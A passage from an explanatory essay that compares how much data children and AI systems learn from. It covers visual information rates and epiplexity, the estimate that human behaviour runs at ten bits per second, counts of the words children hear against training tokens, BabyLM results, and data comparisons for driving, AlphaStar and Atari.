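| The film, watched 100 times | 3.6 trillion | About the same as for one viewing | More than from one viewing, up to a limit |
| A one-page proof of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | About 3,000 | Anything from nothing to a great deal |

Without the key, encrypted video looks like static. Finzi and colleagues prove a closely related result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short key into a long sequence that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from a random one. For an observer with limited computation, the sequence has nearly the highest possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. Anyone who has the key can watch the video, so the amount of usable information depends on the observer as well as the file.

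The information rate is misleading for the repeated film. The eye sends roughly as many bits to the brain during the hundredth viewing as during the first. Koch and colleagues' method would give both viewings the same rate, because it measures how well the signal reflects the picture, not whether the picture is new. Repetition can still help a limited learner, which may miss a good deal the first time.

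The proof is the opposite of static, since a few thousand bits may enable a mathematician to solve a whole class of problems. An observer with unlimited computation would gain nothing from it, because they could find the proof by checking every possible text in order of length. Real readers need the written proof and must also know the definitions it uses. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. It found that as definitions build on one another, their fully written-out length grows exponentially, while their length on the page stays roughly constant.

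A learner can acquire knowledge without outside data. AlphaZero, a program from 2018, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and training method take up very little space, but training leaves megabytes of information in the network's parameters. Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue that computation can create information for a learner unable to work everything out at once. A comparison that counts only incoming data omits this source of information.

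### The two units in the ratio of 15

The appendix's ratio of about 15 comes from the following calculation for a 12-year-old:

Vision: 1.2 × 10⁷ bits/s × 2 × 10⁸ s = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Text: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

The figure of 4 bits per token is an entropy, so it leaves out everything a good model could predict from the preceding text, including text many pages earlier. The figure for vision is an information rate, which Koch and colleagues derived from films shorter than half a minute.

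By Zheng and Meister's figures, the retina compresses the signal from the light-sensitive cells at least tenfold, but it can't remove information the brain already has from an hour ago. A child who spends an hour in one room receives about 43 billion bits at the appendix's rate, or 5.4 gigabytes. Most of this concerns the same walls and furniture, and after the first few minutes a good model of the room could predict nearly all of it from the direction of the child's gaze.

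The appendix says it has not allowed for redundancy over longer periods. It still gives 15 as its best guess in information-theoretic terms, though it divided the text by four and made no such reduction for vision. The effect of this omission depends on how much of what a child sees is new. If the first minute in the room counts in full and each later minute is 10 percent new, the hour contains 6.9 minutes' worth of new information, and the ratio falls from 15 to 1.7. If each later minute is only 1 percent new, the ratio falls to 0.4. These percentages are made up, and no measurement is available to replace them, so the evidence does not show which side has the greater entropy.

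### Ten bits per second or a billion

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in information at about a billion bits per second, and that people act on it at about ten bits per second.

The figure for behaviour comes from tasks in which a person must choose among many possible actions. A skilled typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute. At 5 characters per word, and using Shannon's estimate that English has an entropy of 1 bit per character, this is 10 bits per second. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes the keys, because that does not change the text.

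Other tasks give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's Cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. (The paper also gives the number of arrangements as 4.3 × 10¹⁶, a thousand times too low, but the rate uses the correct 65 bits.) A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second.

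The measurements range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, partly because they count information differently. Listening to English comes to 13 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit, while a study of speech in 17 languages found 39 bits per second. The two calculations probably differ in how much of the predictability in language they account for.

Zheng and Meister estimate sensory input from the cones, the light-sensitive cells used for daylight and colour vision. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye have a combined capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this to a billion and dividing by 10 bits per second, their estimate for human behaviour, gives a ratio of 10⁸, which they say may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

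This factor divides a capacity by a rate that excludes the predictable part. Replacing the capacity of the cones with Koch and colleagues' information rate for the optic nerve reduces the factor from about a hundred million to about a million. The gap is still very large, but two of the original eight orders of magnitude come from the choice of unit and of where to measure.

Critics have mostly objected to the figure of ten bits per second. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of their published comment, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control uses most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei also told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the signals people need to stand and walk, though he found the case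 for conscious tasks convincing.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that posture alone requires about 465 bits per second. He works for Paradromics, a brain implant company with an interest in a high figure. He counts the positions a body could take without allowing for how predictable each is from the one before, so his figure is closer to a capacity than to an entropy.

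In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second sensible for what it measures. Zheng and Meister count turning one face of a Rubik's Cube as a single choice and leave out the finger positions, grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch involved in carrying it out. Jiang adds that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows in their behaviour, and that its size is an open question.

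Unconscious learning matters more than posture for a comparison with training data. Zheng and Meister anticipate this objection and answer it with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Kittens normally see edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40 degrees. According to Zheng and Meister, a brain that adapts perfectly to this change has learned log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

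That number is the saving on each edge the kitten sees. Describing the new range, to the nearest degree at both ends, would take about 15 bits. Both values are tiny, so their point holds for simple statistics such as the distribution of angles. It is less convincing for the shapes of thousands of objects or the way cloth and water move, which can't be described so briefly. They reply that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how unconscious stimuli could get around the limit.

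The result of any comparison with text depends on which of the two rates is used. Over a child's 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, a billion bits per second add up to 2 × 10¹⁷ bits, about 1,250 times the entropy of a 40-trillion-token corpus. Ten bits per second add up to 2 × 10⁹ bits, or 250 megabytes, which is 80,000 times smaller than the corpus's entropy. Neither rate measures how much a child learns. The eye could pick up a billion bits per second, but most of that never leaves the eye. Ten bits per second is the rate at which people can use new information in tasks that can be scored.

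### The argument from blind and deafblind people

In his comment on the LessWrong post, Byrnes argued that the volume of sensory data does not explain human intelligence. He recalled, without checking, that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly need the missing sense.

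Xie and Alanwar reproduce a set of estimates from the 1980s in which vision makes up a smaller share of the total, 89 percent. The estimates are 10 million bits per second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. At these rates, a blind child would receive about 1.2 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits by the age of 12. That is still 1.5 times the entropy of the text corpus, and a deafblind child would receive 1.4 times.

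These numbers are weak because the estimate for touch is decades old and no modern total exists. They also combine the same two units as the ratio of 15. Even so, losing sight cuts the supply of data to about a ninth without a comparable loss of intelligence, which counts against any claim that intelligence grows in proportion to sensory data. This comparison does not show that a child could manage with less data than a text corpus contains.

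Most of the direct evidence comes from adults. According to the studies that Xie and Alanwar review, people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals. They differ most on colour, but share the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do. They acquired much of this knowledge through language. Models trained only on text recover part of it, which suggests that text contains more about the visible world than one might expect.

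Research on deaf children in Nicaragua points to the importance of language. When a school there expanded, its pupils combined the separate signs they had used at home into a shared language within two cohorts. Adults who had learned only the early form of this language as children did worse on tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief. Learners improved on such tests as their vocabulary for mental states grew. Their normal sight did not make up for a language that still lacked words.

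This evidence has several limits. A test of blind adults cannot show whether they learned more slowly as children or needed more help. Blind people also grow up among sighted people who describe the world to them, so they benefit indirectly from other people's sight. In Nicaragua, the cohorts may have differed in more than their language.

Deafblindness from birth is rare, and the best-known deafblind person, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. At 11 waking hours a day and the appendix's rate, her eyes had delivered about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ bits by then, more than the entropy of the whole text corpus. Her later achievements are therefore weak evidence of what a person could learn without any visual data.

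### LeCun's reply about redundancy

LeCun accepts that visual data is highly redundant but regards this as an advantage. Self-supervised learning, the method he favours, hides part of the data and trains a system to predict it from the rest. This works only if the parts are related. A perfectly compressed file has no redundancy and looks like noise, so a system trained on it would learn nothing.

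He is right that redundancy is necessary for learning, and this is true of text too. Shannon's estimate implies that about 80 percent of English is redundant, and language models learn by exploiting this. But redundancy is not sufficient. A lamp that blinks in a fixed cycle is completely redundant, and an observer learns everything about it in one cycle. The hundredth viewing of a film is nearly as redundant, as is the second half of an hour spent in a familiar room. A learner gains the most from prediction when the regularities are real but hard to find, as in rule 54. Epiplexity is an attempt to measure this.

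The reply therefore answers the objection that redundant data should not count, but the comparison with text then depends on which source contains more learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues note that training on text transfers to new tasks more broadly than training on images, and use epiplexity to help explain why. Their comparison concerns image data and present-day networks, whereas a child sees a moving world and can act on it. Estimating the epiplexity of a child's visual experience would require several years of recordings and a network large enough to learn from them.

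## Words a child hears and tokens a model reads

Language is easier to compare than vision because researchers can count words on both sides. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and describes the difference as "close to a million fold".

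If "tens" means 20 trillion and "hundreds" means 200 trillion, the ratio has the following range:

20 trillion ÷ 200 million = 100,000

200 trillion ÷ 200 million = 1,000,000

A million is therefore near the top of Patel's range. DeepSeek reports 33 trillion tokens for its larger model, which gives a ratio of 165,000.

Patel's estimate of the words a child hears is fairly reasonable. Hearing 200 million words at 2,000 an hour takes 100,000 hours, or 15 hours a day for 18 years, and young children are not awake that long. At 12 hours a day the total is 158 million, which raises the ratio of model tokens to human words by about a quarter. Patel also counts each word as one token. Converting at 1.3 tokens per word lowers the ratio by about a quarter, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

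Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. The low end compares a well-read 20-year-old with GPT-3, which he lists at 500 billion tokens. The high end compares a five-year-old who hears little speech with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model he lists at a trillion. If the same two people are compared with a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, the gaps are nearly five and nearly seven orders of magnitude. The growing ratio mostly reflects how much text companies find it worthwhile to use. It does not show that models have become worse at learning, since they became far more capable between 2023 and 2026.

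### Counting the words children hear

Many estimates start from day-long recordings. In the LENA system, the child wears a small recorder for up to 16 hours, and software estimates how many adult words it picked up. According to *Assessment of Communication Abilities in Four Children with Early Bilateral CIs*, a case report on children with cochlear implants, the software ignores stretches in which people talk over each other. It will therefore miss words in a busy household. *Relations among Socioeconomic Status, Perceived Stress, and the Home Language Environment* reports that the software recognises adult and child speech with over 75 percent accuracy.

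Estimates of how many words a child hears in a day depend on both the hourly rate and the number of hours it is applied to. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses an average of 1,537 words an hour for 12 hours a day, or about 18,000 words a day and 561,000 a month. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) found a median of about 3,520 words an hour in eight American homes. But they measured this rate only in 20-minute stretches of continuous speech, and they apply it to at most 8 hours a day, which gives about 28,000 words. Applying their rate to 12 hours would give about 42,000 words a day, or 1.3 million a month, which is above the upper bound of about a million a month in Frank's 2023 article.

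Twelve waking hours a day is also too high for a baby. In *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment*, recordings averaged 15.4 hours, but only 9.1 hours remained after the researchers removed naps.

The number of words children hear varies widely. Frank's lower bound is 100,000 words a month, a tenth of his upper bound. A disputed 1995 study, discussed in Linguistic Discovery's *How much should you talk to your toddler?*, claimed that children in richer homes hear up to 30 million more words over four years than children in poorer ones. That difference, 625,000 words a month, fits within Frank's bounds but covers most of the range between them. The dispute hardly affects a comparison with trillions of tokens.

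A recorder also picks up speech that nobody addresses to the child. Dupoux, in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), assumes that 62 to 64 percent of the speech a child hears is child-directed. In recordings from 61 North American homes, Bergelson (2019) found that this share rises with age. It can be much lower elsewhere. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) cite a study of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little speech meant for them.

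Researchers disagree about whether overheard speech should count toward the words a child hears. Bazin and colleagues cite studies of children learning English in which it had a limited effect. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* notes, however, that children learn to speak at much the same rate across cultures that differ widely in how much adults talk to them. Counting only child-directed speech, using Dupoux's figure for its share, would multiply the ratio of model tokens to child words by 1.6.

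Reading matters more for older children and adults. Frank supposes a keen reader reads two or three books of 100,000 words a week, which adds about 10 million words a year. Over 10 to 15 years, this can double the total. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words by college age, which is plausible only for someone who reads a lot or lives among talkative people.

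| Age | Words | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 6–27 million | Transcripts from eight homes (Raviv and colleagues) |
| 3 | 20 million | Average monthly rate in 2026, extended to 36 months (Frank) |
| 3 | 30–40 million | Approximate upper bound in 2026 (Frank) |
| 5 | 6–60 million | Lower and upper bounds in 2023 (Frank) |
| 5 | 50 million | Figure from earlier studies (Bazin and colleagues) |
| 13 | 100 million | Size of the larger BabyLM corpus (The Transmitter) |
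| 18 | 200 million | 2,000 words an hour (*The data black hole at the center of AI*) |
| 20 | 30–200 million | Speech only, 2023 (Frank) |
| 20 | Up to 400 million | Speech and heavy reading, 2023 (Frank) |
| College age | 350 million | Earlier estimate (Houghton and colleagues) |

The highest figure for a 20-year-old is 67 times the lowest for a five-year-old. Most of the difference between rows comes from age and reading, so choosing a different person can change the ratio of words to tokens more than measuring the same person more accurately.

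Patel argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent, but he gives no count. Signs are language too, even though a microphone cannot record them, so a deaf child in a signing family may receive about as much language as a hearing child does.

### What a token count includes

The number of tokens per word depends on the text and the tokenizer. Houghton and colleagues get 150 million tokens from the BabyLM corpus, or about 1.5 per word. Frank gets 47 million from 24 million words of transcribed family conversation, or nearly 2 per word. Mixing the units can mislead even at this small scale. Houghton and colleagues compare their 150 million tokens with the 350 million words a college-age person has encountered, and conclude that their models were trained on a little less than half as much language.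 In words, the corpus is about 100 million, or 29 percent of the person's total.

*The BabyLM Challenge* contains a larger slip. It says that a typical training set of over a trillion words is 1,000 times what an average 13-year-old has experienced. With 100 million words at that age, it is 10,000 times. (The article also says that a baby would have to hear 200 million words a day until the age of 13 to match a model, and this is right.)

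Repetition is harder to settle. Small models are usually trained on the same corpus 3 to 10 times. The organisers of BabyLM at first set no limit on repetition, arguing that people can return to their memories of language. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence for this, and that a child hears each sentence only once.

Word counts are also harder to interpret when another model wrote the training text. Feng and colleagues trained small models on TinyDialogues, a set of short conversations between children and adults that GPT-4 wrote. The small models learned directly from at most 200 million words, but that count leaves out the vast corpus GPT-4 needed before it could write the conversations.

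The same difficulty arises with frontier models, because a count of the text used in initial training doesn't include the attempts they make during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts. Patel regards this as a way of producing synthetic data, and says a model may make hundreds to thousands of attempts at one task.

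Finally, many companies keep the size of their training corpora secret. One of Frank's three figures for models, 3.6 trillion tokens, came from a leak. The upper end of Patel's range, the only part that supports "a million fold", is therefore much less certain than DeepSeek's published total.

### The two sides learn different things

By about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do. A frontier model learns syntax from its trillions of tokens, but also programming, law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the ratio of the two totals doesn't measure how much more data it needs to learn grammar. Comparing the two learners would require finding the number of words at which a model reaches the child's level.

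Frank pointed out in 2023 that researchers often test language models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He expected a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults can pass most tests written for language models after being exposed to far less language than the models.

That is a good reply for any single test, but one adult does not know every subject. A fairer human total might add up the words that many specialists have heard and read. If each has taken in 400 million, a thousand of them have taken in 400 billion, even counting their childhoods separately. DeepSeek's corpus, at about 25 trillion words, is still some 60 times larger. Breadth of knowledge can explain a large part of the ratio, but how large depends on how many specialists a model is supposed to replace.

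### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

The BabyLM competition avoids part of this problem by limiting the text to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. A common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.50. Individual people score close to 0.90, and the majority answer of a group scores 0.96.

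In 2024, a model called GPT-BERT won both tracks. It combines two kinds of training. GPT models learn to predict the next word, while BERT models learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Bazin and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Words in corpus | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 0.75 |
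| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Its different training method more than made up for having a tenth of the text, at least on this test. Neural networks differ in how much text they need, so a ratio based on one kind of model may not apply to another.

Both winners of the 2025 round built on GPT-BERT, changing the training to hide easy words less often. That round introduced the limit of ten passes through the corpus. GPT-BERT still has the highest BLiMP score in the retrospective. The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

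Several attempts to copy childhood more closely have failed. Presenting simple sentences first, as adults do when teaching children to read, has not consistently helped. In 2024, the competition added images to the text, but no team beat the organisers' own models. The content of the corpus also seems to matter little, since GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of family conversation scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues see this as a sign that children and language models learn differently, because a good model of a child should respond to a child's surroundings.

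A corpus with a realistic number of words for a child can still differ from what a child hears. GPT-BERT's winning entry used equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model. About 19 percent of the words in this mix were transcribed speech, and about 10 percent were child-directed.

### Rare constructions

BLiMP covers common grammar, but linguists who think children are born with some knowledge of language base their case on constructions that children rarely hear. Small models do badly on these. GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 0.65 on PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions, and barely beat chance on forming questions.

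The classic example concerns sentences with two auxiliary verbs. To turn "the boy who is happy can sing" into a question, English speakers move the second auxiliary to the front, giving "can the boy who is happy sing?" Moving the first would produce "is the boy who happy can sing?" Children learn the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Models trained on about 10 million words of family conversation tended to follow word order instead.

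More text did not solve this in the range researchers tested. Models failed at questions in similar ways after 10 million and 50 million words, and their scores on some related constructions fell as the corpus grew. When a score doesn't rise with more data, nobody can say how many more words the model would need, so this part of the gap can't be expressed as a ratio.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM neither refutes nor confirms the argument for inborn knowledge of language, although some writers have claimed that it refutes it. The failure of one kind of network shows little about what other learners without built-in grammar could do.

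### Models trained on the input of individual children

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on his head. That is about five days of waking time, at 12 hours a day. The model learned to match some everyday words with pictures.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children wore cameras at some point between the ages of 6 and 36 months. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts and another on all of them together. The results for the larger of their two GPT-2 models were as follows, with 50 percent as chance on all three tests:

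| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Inheriting properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 single families | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The second test checks, for instance, whether a model can infer that a made-up kind of animal shares the properties of animals in general. Grammar scores improved with more text, but scores on the other two tests stayed at chance. A three-year-old knows more about the world than such a model does, though much of that knowledge must come from direct experience.

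These models received only part of what a child hears. At Frank's average rate, 142,000 words is about eight days of listening, and even the largest family's transcript covers less than six weeks. The experiment shows how scores rise with small amounts of real conversation, but not what a model would learn from everything one child hears.

Raviv and colleagues, who work with the neuroscientist Uri Hasson at Princeton, came much closer to that. They recorded 15 families for 12 to 14 hours a day over the first 1,000 days of a child's life, and have analysed eight of them. *Science* published the study in the autumn of 2026. For each child, the team trained a separate model as follows:

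1. Software transcribed the speech near the child, which came to between 6 and 27 million words.
2. A speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud, to remove background noise.
3. One part of the model learned to divide the sound into short units, without any information about the sounds or words of English.
4. Another part learned to predict the next unit. The team counted a word as learned once the model had correctly predicted its sounds at least 15 times.
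5. The model went through the recordings in order, one day at a time, and after each day it repeated material from earlier days.

The team compared the results with monthly reports from parents on which of 649 common words their child understood. The models reached the same stages of vocabulary growth as the children, with an average timing error of 22 days. The results depended heavily on the amount of speech. For one child, called Coral in the study, a model given 30 percent of the daily speech learned only 80 of the words by 24 months, and a model given 10 percent learned none.

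This result appears to close the gap in data, but there are three reasons for caution. The first is that Coral's model learned poorly from a single pass and needed 25 to 30 passes over each day's words. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so her model processed 250 to 300 million. The brain replays experiences during sleep, but nobody has shown that infants replay speech this often.

The timing also matches partly because the team chose the number of repetitions, the frequency of updates and the learning schedule for each child to fit that child's vocabulary curve. For example, it timed the main rise in the learning rate to the age at which the child understood half the words. The 22 days therefore measure how well the model can fit a child's progress and don't test whether it can predict that progress.

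The child and the model again learned different things. A parent reports that the child understands "dog", while the model only has to predict how the word continues, with no pictures, objects or people to connect with the sound.

### Children's word learning speeds up

Frank's 2026 study compares how the two kinds of learner progress, instead of how far they get. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word at age t are

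P/(1 − P) = e^(ξ − δ) × H × (t/18)^κ

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency at learning, δ is the difficulty of the word, H is the number of waking hours in a month and t is in months. The exponent κ shows how quickly the odds grow with age. It is 1 if every word heard counts equally throughout childhood, and higher if words heard later count for more.

Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose an 18-month-old has a 5 percent chance of saying a certain word. With κ = 1, the chance rises to about 7 percent at 24 months. With κ = 10.6, the odds rise 21-fold and the chance reaches about 53 percent.

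To imitate growing up, he then trained GPT-2 models on 18 corpora of family conversation, ten models per corpus. The corpora ranged from half a million words to 24 million, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ were around 1. Each doubling of the text removed about 20 percent of the avoidable error in predicting words, however much text the model had already seen. At that rate, halving that error takes nearly nine times as much text.

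This could explain much of the difference in data, because a learner that gets better at learning needs fewer examples of each new word, while one that does not must keep multiplying its data. Frank calls this a candidate explanation because he compared statistical fits and did not change how children learn.

The acceleration is unlikely to come from children hearing more speech as they get older. Even if the number of words a child hears per day grew in proportion to age, the running total would grow with the square of age, and κ would be only about 2. Some of the acceleration may come from physical development. Children's memory improves, and *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank and Zettersten, 2026) found that children keep getting better at recognising words until the age of five. The parents reported which words their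 children said, so better control of the mouth and voice may also look like faster learning. Children can also use words they know to work out new ones.

Raviv and colleagues' models do follow the children's curves, including the fast middle part. But their training schedule increases the learning rate and the hours of speech as the simulated child gets older. The acceleration may come from that schedule, so their result is compatible with Frank's.

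### How large the gap is for common grammar

The BLiMP scores allow a rough estimate of the ratio of a model's words to a child's for the same outcome. GPT-BERT gained 5 points when its corpus grew from 10 to 100 million words. If that rate held for each further tenfold increase, it would reach the individual human score of 0.90 at about 630 million words and the group score of 0.96 at 10 billion. These are 13 and 200 times the 50 million words that a child has heard by age five. DeepSeek's corpus is 500,000 times the child's total.

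This extrapolation uses only two points and may be too optimistic because scores rise least on the hardest constructions. It also ignores repeated passes through the corpus. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the gap for common grammar would be two to a little over three orders of magnitude, well below the five or six that Patel gives for everything a frontier model learns.

The gap is wider for learning a new task on the spot. Frank wrote in 2023 that even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game, whereas models trained on similar amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations. In 2026, he still found that models usually gain this ability only after training on far more text than children receive. He mentions one possible exception, models trained specifically to learn new words from a few examples.

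## Hours of practice and what counts as earlier learning

A child who learns a new board game in an evening already knows what turns, rules and winning are. In a comparison with a machine, counting only that evening gives a learning time several orders of magnitude shorter than also counting the years in which the child learned these things. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance from a stated starting point, but most quoted ratios leave out either the level or the starting point.

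### Driving

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. Byrnes uses 30. Writers usually give the machine's practice in miles. The robotaxi company Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Two months later, the chief executive of its parent company put the total at over 300 million, according to Sina's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

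Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles by May 2026 with a system that a person must supervise, according to Sina's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). Elon Musk had said the company would need about that much data for safe driving without supervision. Tesla's robotaxis have covered only 10 million miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and the company did not say whether this includes supervised trips. Counts of Tesla's "miles driven" can therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on whether they cover customers' cars or robotaxis.

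These totals measure how far the cars drove, not how much data the companies trained on. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, or 5.6 million miles, and left out every autonomous mile. Its models learned to predict the next 11 seconds of traffic from the previous 5. They received the positions of other road users as input, so the 447,000 hours do not include whatever data was used to train Waymo's software to find those road users in camera images, and are best read as a low estimate.

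The table below divides three machine totals by three human ones. It converts miles to hours at 25 miles an hour and assumes a teenager has been awake for 14 hours a day. The last row adds every hour lived by a single line of ancestors over 500 million years.

| Human starting point | Human hours | Waymo study (447,000 hours) | Waymo's total (12 million hours) | Tesla's supervised total (400 million hours) |
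|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 20 | 22,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
| Practice and 16 years of life | 82,000 | 5.5 | 150 | 4,900 |
| Practice, life and evolution | 4.4 × 10¹² | 1/10,000,000 | 1/370,000 | 1/11,000 |

Patel writes that the gap is at least three to four orders of magnitude even if the 16 years count as training data. Only Tesla's supervised total supports this. With Waymo's training set, the gap is less than one order of magnitude. The gap for a complete driving system probably lies between these, since Waymo also trains in simulation and cites tens of billions of simulated miles.

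Counting all 16 years favors the machine, because much of a teenager's earlier experience does not help with driving. If only a tenth of those years helps, the ratio of 5.5 becomes 55. Waymo's cars also start with prior information, since they carry detailed maps of the streets they drive on.

The comparison also depends on the target. A teenager with 20 hours of practice may pass a driving test, but a robotaxi company has to show that its cars rarely crash. According to Sina, Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision every 660,000 miles, though experts dispute how Tesla counts collisions. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system does at least as well, engineers need about three times that distance, or 2 million miles, without a major collision. That is 4,000 times as far as a teenager drives in 20 hours, and engineers would need those miles even if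 the system had learned as quickly as the teenager.

### AlphaStar's 13,300 years

In 2019, AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the highest league in the strategy game StarCraft II. Writers often say that it played for thousands of years. The paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, does not give a total, but the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* derives one from its technical details:

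1. Twelve versions of the program trained in parallel, each processing about 50,000 game steps per second.
2. Each step went through training twice, so about 25,000 of them were new. Over the 12 versions this makes 300,000 new steps per second.
3. A step lasted 0.369 seconds of game time on average, so each second of training produced about 110,700 seconds of play.
4. Training lasted 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds. The product is 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,300 years.

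The number of matches running at once provides a check on this estimate. Each version ran 16,000, for a total of 192,000. At normal speed, that many matches would produce 23,000 years of play in 44 days, so the estimate implies that they ran at a little over half speed, which is plausible. The second step of the estimate is less certain. If each game step went through training three times instead of two, the total would be 8,900 years.

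The total covers all 12 versions, or about 1,100 years each. According to bit-tech, DeepMind said each version of an earlier AlphaStar had experienced up to 200 years of play. Counting one version alone is also misleading, because it learned by playing against the others.

Before self-play, AlphaStar learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which come to 18.5 years at about 10 minutes each. Imitation alone put it among the top 16 percent of human players, and 13,300 years of self-play raised it to the top 0.15 percent. According to the LessWrong post, a person can become "competitive" in well under a year of play. If the person takes a full year, AlphaStar needed about 18 times as much game time to reach the top 16 percent and about 13,300 times as much to reach the top 0.15 percent. "Competitive" could describe either level, so it is unclear which ratio to use.

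### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a more recent program that reverses the usual result. It starts without any knowledge of a game and gets 100,000 decisions to learn it, which is just under two hours of play at four frames per decision and 60 frames a second. The program learns to predict what will happen after each possible action, searches through these predictions before it moves, and goes back over old play as its predictions improve.

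The standard score sets random play at 0 and a human reference score at 1:

(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

EfficientZero V2 averages 2.43 over 26 Atari games, with a median of 1.29. Breakout (13.8) and Demon Attack (12.4) together contribute over 40 percent of the total, and without them the average falls to about 1.5.

The program beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games and loses in the other 11 (42 percent). In 9 games, about a third, the human outscores every program in the comparison. In Private Eye, a detective game with few rewards, EfficientZero V2 scores 100 and the human nearly 70,000. According to the LessWrong post, the programs tend to win fast games with frequent rewards and lose those that require long exploration. A person who sees a maze or a locked door already has some idea what to try, while a program that starts from nothing has to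 find out by chance.

Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours. He had earlier argued that AlphaZero's 40 million games of self-play would matter even if all but 100 of them had taken place "in its head". People pay little attention to their senses while they imagine a game or replay a memory, so such practice takes up waking time. A comparison with a brain should therefore count the imagined play too, although two hours is the right number for an engineer who has plenty of computing power and little real data.

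### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much people benefit from earlier learning. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, they built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that removed visual cues players normally rely on, without changing the layout or the shortest solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

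| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces are solid or climbable | 4.7 | 10.7 |
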